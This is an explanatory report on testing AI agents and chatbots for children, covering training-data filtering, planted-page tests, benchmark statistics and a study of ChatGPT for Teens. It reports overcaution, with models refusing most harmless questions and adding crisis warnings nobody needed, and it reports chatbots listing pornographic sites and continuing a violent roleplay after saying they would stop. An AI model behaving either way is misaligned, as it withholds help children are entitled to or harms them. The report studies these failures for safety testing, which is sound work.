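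One example suggests a drawback. When the researchers removed the word "bloodshed" from a sentence about observers who had failed to stop it, one version of KidLM suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun". The model had to guess the word from the rest of the sentence, so this wasn't a fair test of simplification. Still, a model that rates "fun" as more likely than "killing" in that sentence would be poorly suited to explaining the witch trials.

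### Removing unsuitable text from the training data

A less drastic approach is to train on the usual large collection but filter out the worst material. The best evidence for this comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that could help someone understand biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. On one test of the unwanted knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't suffer. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after extensive further training on the subject.

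The filtered models could still use the knowledge when a document supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the abstract. Filtering the training data therefore can't replace checking pages, but doing both covers what a model learns in training and what it reads afterward.

In principle, this combination would suit children of different ages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to sensitive documents only when it serves trusted users. A children's product could likewise give the model a health service's pages on contraception when the user is fifteen, but not when the user is six. Nobody has shown that this would work. Knowledge about sex or violence appears throughout novels, news and history, and would be much harder to filter out than specialised biology.

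*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it. That would be a serious weakness in a children's agent, which has to notice when a child describes bullying or abuse.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

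| Treatment after training | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Training on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Without any treatment, the model trained on some toxic text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, though sometimes only slightly. Li and colleagues argue that a model with enough examples forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit from steering shrank when more than about 10% of the training text was toxic. These are very small models, and Perspective API supplied the toxicity scores, so the result is a reason for caution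 about filtering, not a recommendation to train on toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how the two sets of findings might fit together. Precise facts appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents can keep the facts out of the model. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, but it is plausible. For a children's model, the hypothesis would favour filtering out detailed methods of self-harm while keeping enough examples of cruelty for the model to recognise it.

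Few makers of children's products could train a model from scratch on filtered data. Most have to choose among existing models, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned filtering their training data didn't say precisely what they had removed.

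## Testing the whole system and judging a product

A designer who can't find out what a model learned in training can still test what the finished product does. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because two checks can miss the same page. It still makes sense to test the parts first, since failures there are easier to find and explain.

### A test plan in order

The designer should write down the pass levels before the first test, since it is tempting to accept almost any result afterwards.

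Testers first run the question check, the page check and the output check separately, on examples that people have labelled under the product's own policy. This gives each check's recall and false positive rate by subject and age band.

Next, the designer tests the parts together by planting unsuitable text where the agent will find it. Suppose the designer adds an unsuitable passage to saved copies of 300 suitable pages and has the agent answer an innocent question from each. The page check catches 270 of the passages. The model leaves the passage out of 18 of the other 30 answers, and the output check blocks eight of the remaining 12. Four unsuitable answers get through, or 1.3% of the 300 questions. If one real question in 100 leads to such a page, about 1 in 7,500 questions in ordinary use will get an unsuitable answer.

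This estimate depends heavily on the "one in 100" figure, and it leaves out unsuitable answers that come from the model's memory. Saved pages make the test repeatable but can't reveal problems with redirects or scripts, so testers should also run some of the questions on the live web.

A check that works on the first message of a conversation can fail on the twentieth, after the child has mentioned skipping meals or the model has started playing a character. Testers therefore also hold conversations of 20 or 30 messages and record when the first failure occurs. Each conversation counts as one test because the replies within it aren't independent.

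A system that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so the designer also needs a few hundred harmless questions that the system must answer, including some that sound alarming, like the witch question. If the system blocks ten of 200, the true rate of wrong blocks is probably between 2.4% and 9%. If eight of those ten are about puberty, the system has a problem with that subject, even if its overall rate is low.

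Finally, a small group of children uses the product while adults read every conversation, with the parents' consent and the children's knowledge. Children write things that testers wouldn't think of. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) analysed 282 messages from a science class in Singapore and 26,525 from a chatbot that several teachers used. One pupil asked for pornographic websites, and the chatbot listed some. Another wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" One teacher noticed that unsuitable questions were far more common when pupils worked alone than in groups. A trial with a teacher in the room will therefore probably underestimate the problems at home.

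### How many clean tests are enough

If a system fails at a true rate *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 300 clean tests are fairly weak evidence, because the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a child who asks four questions a day would get an unsuitable answer about every 25 days. Even at 1 in 10,000, a product with 1,000 children each asking ten questions a day would produce an average of one unsuitable answer a day. A single failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

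The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If a designer writes 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the 300 tests count as only 30 and the bound is about 10%. The questions must also resemble what children ask, or be harder than that.

Published intervals can hide this uncertainty. One model refused all 50 of *MinorBench*'s questions about sex, and Khoo and colleagues give a 95% interval from 100% to 100%. They calculated it by resampling the results, which always gives 100% when every result is a refusal. By the 3/*n* rule, the model might still fail to refuse up to 6% of such questions.

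### What the published test sets measure

*MinorBench* measures how often a model refuses to answer 299 handwritten questions on six subjects. Khoo and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. The models refused 4% to 29% of the questions when told only that they were teaching assistants for children, and 22% to 97% when told that they were maths tutors and must not answer anything irrelevant.

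Adding a reminder to keep the answer safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old lowered the refusal rate of all six models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 87% to 67%. The models may have become less careful or started giving suitable answers instead of refusing, and a count of refusals can't distinguish the two. A maths tutor that refuses everything except maths gets a high score but would also refuse the witch question. Some of the questions deserve an answer, such as one from a child whose friend has called them a sissy.

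Refusals can be good or bad, and a child who gets a vague one may keep asking. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) therefore grade responses to 200 prompts on a scale from 0 to 5 in *Safe-Child-LLM*. They adapted the prompts for ages 7–12 and 13–17, mostly from collections designed to provoke models into giving adults harmful answers.

*SproutBench* scores models on six qualities, including safety, emotional support and educational value. Xing and colleagues tested 47 open models on it, and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had the highest average, 4.61 out of 5. Llama 2 models refused unusually often in the tests by Rath and colleagues, so its high score may come partly from caution. The paper also gives the origin of only 883 of the 1,283 prompts.

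*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models with 500 prompts on 12 subjects. Eight of the subjects concern people who use AI against children, for example for grooming or extortion, so the other four are the most relevant to the designer of a children's product. Claude Fable 5 failed only 2.3% of all the prompts, but 26% of those in which a child used it in place of a therapist. GPT-5.5 failed 56% of the prompts in which the user treated it as a person.

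KORA, a public benchmark, uses short conversations instead of single messages. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results* reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios. Models scored 16% on academic dishonesty and 27% on avoiding unhealthy attachment. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores by 26 points on average, which agrees with the KIDBench results. KORA also tested 11 popular apps in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*.

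| Test set | Size | Messages from the child | What it measures | Results | Tests browsing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | 299 prompts | One | Refusals | 4–97% refused, depending on model and instructions | No |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 200 prompts | One | How the model refuses or complies | 30–40% failures, according to Xing and colleagues | No |
| SproutBench | 1,283 prompts | One | Six qualities, each scored 0–5 | Model averages from 3.26 to 4.61 | No |
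| CAREBench | 500 prompts | One | Whether the model declines, calms or redirects | 2.3–58% failures | No |
| KORA, models | 25 risks, three age bands | Usually three | Failing, adequate or exemplary | Nearly half failing | No |
| KORA, apps | 104 conversations per app | Several | The same grades, plus 22 checks of the product's design | 47% failing | Not separately |

None of these tests measures how well a system screens web pages. KORA's app test uses each app's normal interface, so an app may search the web during a conversation. However, the grade doesn't distinguish between a bad page and a bad answer. These test sets can help designers choose the answering model, but designers have to build the planted-page test themselves. KORA publishes its code, so developers can run its conversations against their own product, including the product's filters.

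### Automated judges and simulated children

Reading 30,000 answers at one minute each would take a person 500 hours, so most of these projects use a language model as the judge. If the judge catches only 80% of unsuitable answers and finds none in *n* tests, the upper bound on the rate of unsuitable answers rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of suitable answers will make a flawless product appear to fail 2% of the time, so people have to read the flagged answers.

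People also disagree with one another. When a second parent rated responses for *CAREBench*, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. The panel of three AI judges reached a kappa of 0.55 against the parents' labels, so it agreed with a parent about as well as another parent would. But 70% of the panel's score came from Claude Opus 4.6, and two of the seven models the panel judged were Claude models. The weighting could favour those two models, although Krishna-Kumar and colleagues set it to match human labels. A canned refusal to every prompt passed 99.9% of the time, which is another reason to test harmless questions separately.

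Simulated children make long test conversations practical. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated children at four stages of development. In KORA's tests, one model plays the child and another grades the conversation. By KORA's own account, its simulated children may not talk like real ones, even though experts reviewed the scenarios, and its short conversations miss attachments that grow over weeks.

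Test sets can also contain simple mistakes. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* describes an audit that found 321 items with no message from the child, which the team then repaired. A designer should read a sample of the test items as well as the answers. Simulated children are useful for finding failures before a trial, but a product that passes tests with them still needs a trial with real children.

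### What tests of toys and apps have found

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The testers rated 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable, including material on self-harm, drugs and risky activities. The toys handled simple requests adequately when their speech recognition worked, and they consistently objected to obvious stereotypes.

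The 27% comes from a test in which adults asked about sensitive subjects as well as playing freely, so it isn't the rate in ordinary play. In a poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher, but the 4% is a share of parents and the 27% is a share of responses, so the two can't be compared. Another 33% of the parents weren't sure whether it had, which does show how little parents hear of what the toys say.

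In KORA's test of 11 apps, graded from A to E, one app got a B and none got an A. Ten of the apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations. Apps made for schools did better than companion apps and general assistants, which is mildly encouraging for a curated product.

These results are better for comparing types of app than for judging one risk in one app. KORA ran four conversations per risk on each app, and four clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.)

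### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's mode for users aged 13 to 17 has had a much larger test. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published results from more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the mode's August launch and half after. Three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

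Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every tester request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally didn't supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinical reviewers considered much of its advice sound. Among its responses to the 201 prompts, the share that involved a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

Other protections were weaker. The share of those responses naming any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%, and the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. ChatGPT missed the institute's 95% pass level for three of the five most severe kinds of harm. In some roleplay, it said it wouldn't continue a violent scene and then continued it. Teenagers could get around some of the study and time limits that parents had set. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13.

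The most disputed finding is that parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on teen accounts for up to an hour. The testers had created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked them to parent accounts. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager says.

OpenAI objects that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help page. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't say how many. If there were only five, receiving no alerts from any of them would be consistent with a system that sends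 an alert in up to 45% of such conversations.

OpenAI's objection considerably weakens the finding about new accounts, but it doesn't explain the results from two accounts that testers used for weeks. The psychiatrists judged that 792 of the prompts on those accounts called for a crisis resource, and the parents received four alerts. Alerts aren't meant to follow every message, but the two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch came within an hour. The objection also doesn't affect the findings about hotlines and roleplay.

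The institute acknowledges that ChatGPT's underlying model may have changed between the rounds before and after the launch, so the new mode didn't necessarily cause the differences. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose services it evaluates. This conflict of interest would more naturally make the group lenient towards OpenAI, but the group gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable". Money from OpenAI's competitors could make it harsher. Readers can use the published methods and examples to check the findings without relying on the group's independence.

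### England's product standards as a checklist

The Department for Education's standards, updated in January 2026, are the most useful public checklist for a product that schools might buy. They are guidance and contain almost no numbers.

| What the department expects | How to measure it | Pass level in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering works throughout a conversation | Failures at the 1st, 10th and 30th messages | "Effectively and reliably" |
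| Filtering covers several languages, images, misspellings and abbreviations | Recall and false positive rate for each | None, and no list of languages |
| Filtering works on any device with a school account | The same test on a school laptop and a pupil's phone | Full moderation on every device |
| Responses fit the context of the conversation | People's ratings of a sample | None |
| Logs record prompts and responses | Compare test messages with the log | Everything recorded |
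| Staff get alerts about harmful content and possible safeguarding issues | Share of planted disclosures that cause an alert, and the delay | An "agreed timescale" for high-risk alerts |
| The child gets an explanation of a block | Whether a notice appears, and whether children understand it | In real time, in age-appropriate language, with no reading level |
| The supplier tests new versions before release | Test reports | "Sufficient" testing |
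| The supplier has a formal complaints process | Time taken to resolve a test complaint | "Quickly" |

Every item can be measured at least in part, but only the ones about devices and logs have a clear pass level. A supplier could claim to meet the others with a filter that misses a third of unsuitable material. Schools can set the missing pass levels in their contracts. For example, a school might require that the product send an alert within 15 minutes for at least 95 of 100 planted disclosures, and block no more than 5% of harmless questions in any subject.

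The department added the sections on mental health, manipulation, and cognitive and emotional development in the January update. A product should recognise signs of distress, direct the child to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead. Testers can use planted conversations to measure how well a product detects distress, but they can't measure its effect on a child's development before launch. The department therefore expects suppliers to publish a plan for tracking that effect.

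The law requires some filtering. If the product searches live websites, the Online Safety Act requires strong age checks to keep children away from primary priority content, such as pornography. The US law on school filters concerns images, so it does little about an AI's written answers.

### Alerts and appeals

Alerts have the same base-rate problem as page checks. Suppose 500 pupils each send ten messages a day, and five of the 5,000 messages reveal that a child is in danger. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would send about 54 alerts a day, of which four or five would be real. Checking them at three minutes each would take nearly three hours. Staff would probably start skimming and could miss a real disclosure.

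A product can sensibly send explicit mentions of suicide, self-harm or abuse to a named adult immediately and collect the rest in a weekly report. The alert should include the time and enough of the conversation for the adult to act on. ChatGPT's alerts warned that a child might have discussed suicide or self-harm but did not include when. The institute found that AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers were faster, leading to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

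Too many warnings can also tire children, and a teenager who has learned to skip them may miss one that matters. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them.

When a child appeals against a block, a reviewer should see the page and the reason for the block, then decide within a day. The reviewer doesn't need the child's name. A pupil who wants to read about contraception is unlikely to appeal if the request goes to their own teacher.

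Appeals alone give a distorted picture, because children will probably appeal more often about games than about health. Staff should also review a random sample of blocks, perhaps 100 a month, and a random sample of the answers that got through, since a child may not report an unsuitable one. If reviewers check 300 random answers a month for a year and find nothing wrong, the failure rate is probably below about 0.08%, provided the system hasn't changed.

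### Retesting after an update

The count of clean tests has to start again after any update to the model, the policy or the threshold. New models aren't always safer for children. According to Herlin, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on child safety, and Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. An average can also hide much larger changes on individual topics. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% for substance-use prompts.

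The easiest way to find such changes is to run the old and new versions on the same few hundred prompts. People then read only the answers whose verdict changed, in either direction. The set should include the harmless questions and the pages with planted passages. It should also include some prompts that the developers have never seen, because otherwise they may fix the failures on the prompts they know and miss similar ones. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have held back part of their collection for this purpose.

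Some of the maintenance needs no AI. KORA found that Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline disconnected since 2023. Each term, someone should call every number in the product's templates and check that the safeguarding lead who receives the product's alerts still works at the school.

### The privacy cost of logs

Monitoring, appeals and retesting all use records of what children wrote, and those records may include worries they have told nobody else. The Department for Education expects products to record prompts and responses, but to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and to restrict access to authorised staff. It doesn't specify how long to keep the records. Products can detect some of the warning signs it lists, such as a sudden increase in use at night, only by keeping a history of each child's use.

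Companies vary widely in how they keep and use children's data. The maker of the toy Grem keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks, according to KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that OpenAI uses teenagers' chats to train its models by default, and that deleting a chat affects only future training. In England, the department expects companies not to train models on pupils' personal data without a lawful basis.

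Monitoring may also stop children from asking some questions. A teacher in Singapore thought pupils felt safe with the chatbot and so asked it things they might never ask an adult. UK data-protection guidance requires products to tell children clearly when someone is monitoring them, which is fair but may discourage such questions. An alert may be worth the intrusion when a child is distressed, but it probably isn't when a child has an ordinary question about puberty.

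A product can reduce the privacy risk by keeping different records for different purposes. It might keep the full text of conversations for 30 days, or for as long as the safeguarding case requires if a conversation caused a serious alert. Once these periods end, it would store only counts of questions, blocks and errors by subject. Reviewers of random samples can work on text with the names removed, although a program that removes names will miss some, and a child's story can identify the child anyway.

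Removing every identifier makes the records less useful. Khoo and colleagues studied logs that contained no pupil IDs, so they couldn't tell how many children had written the messages. Giving each child a random code that only the safeguarding lead could match to a name would solve this.
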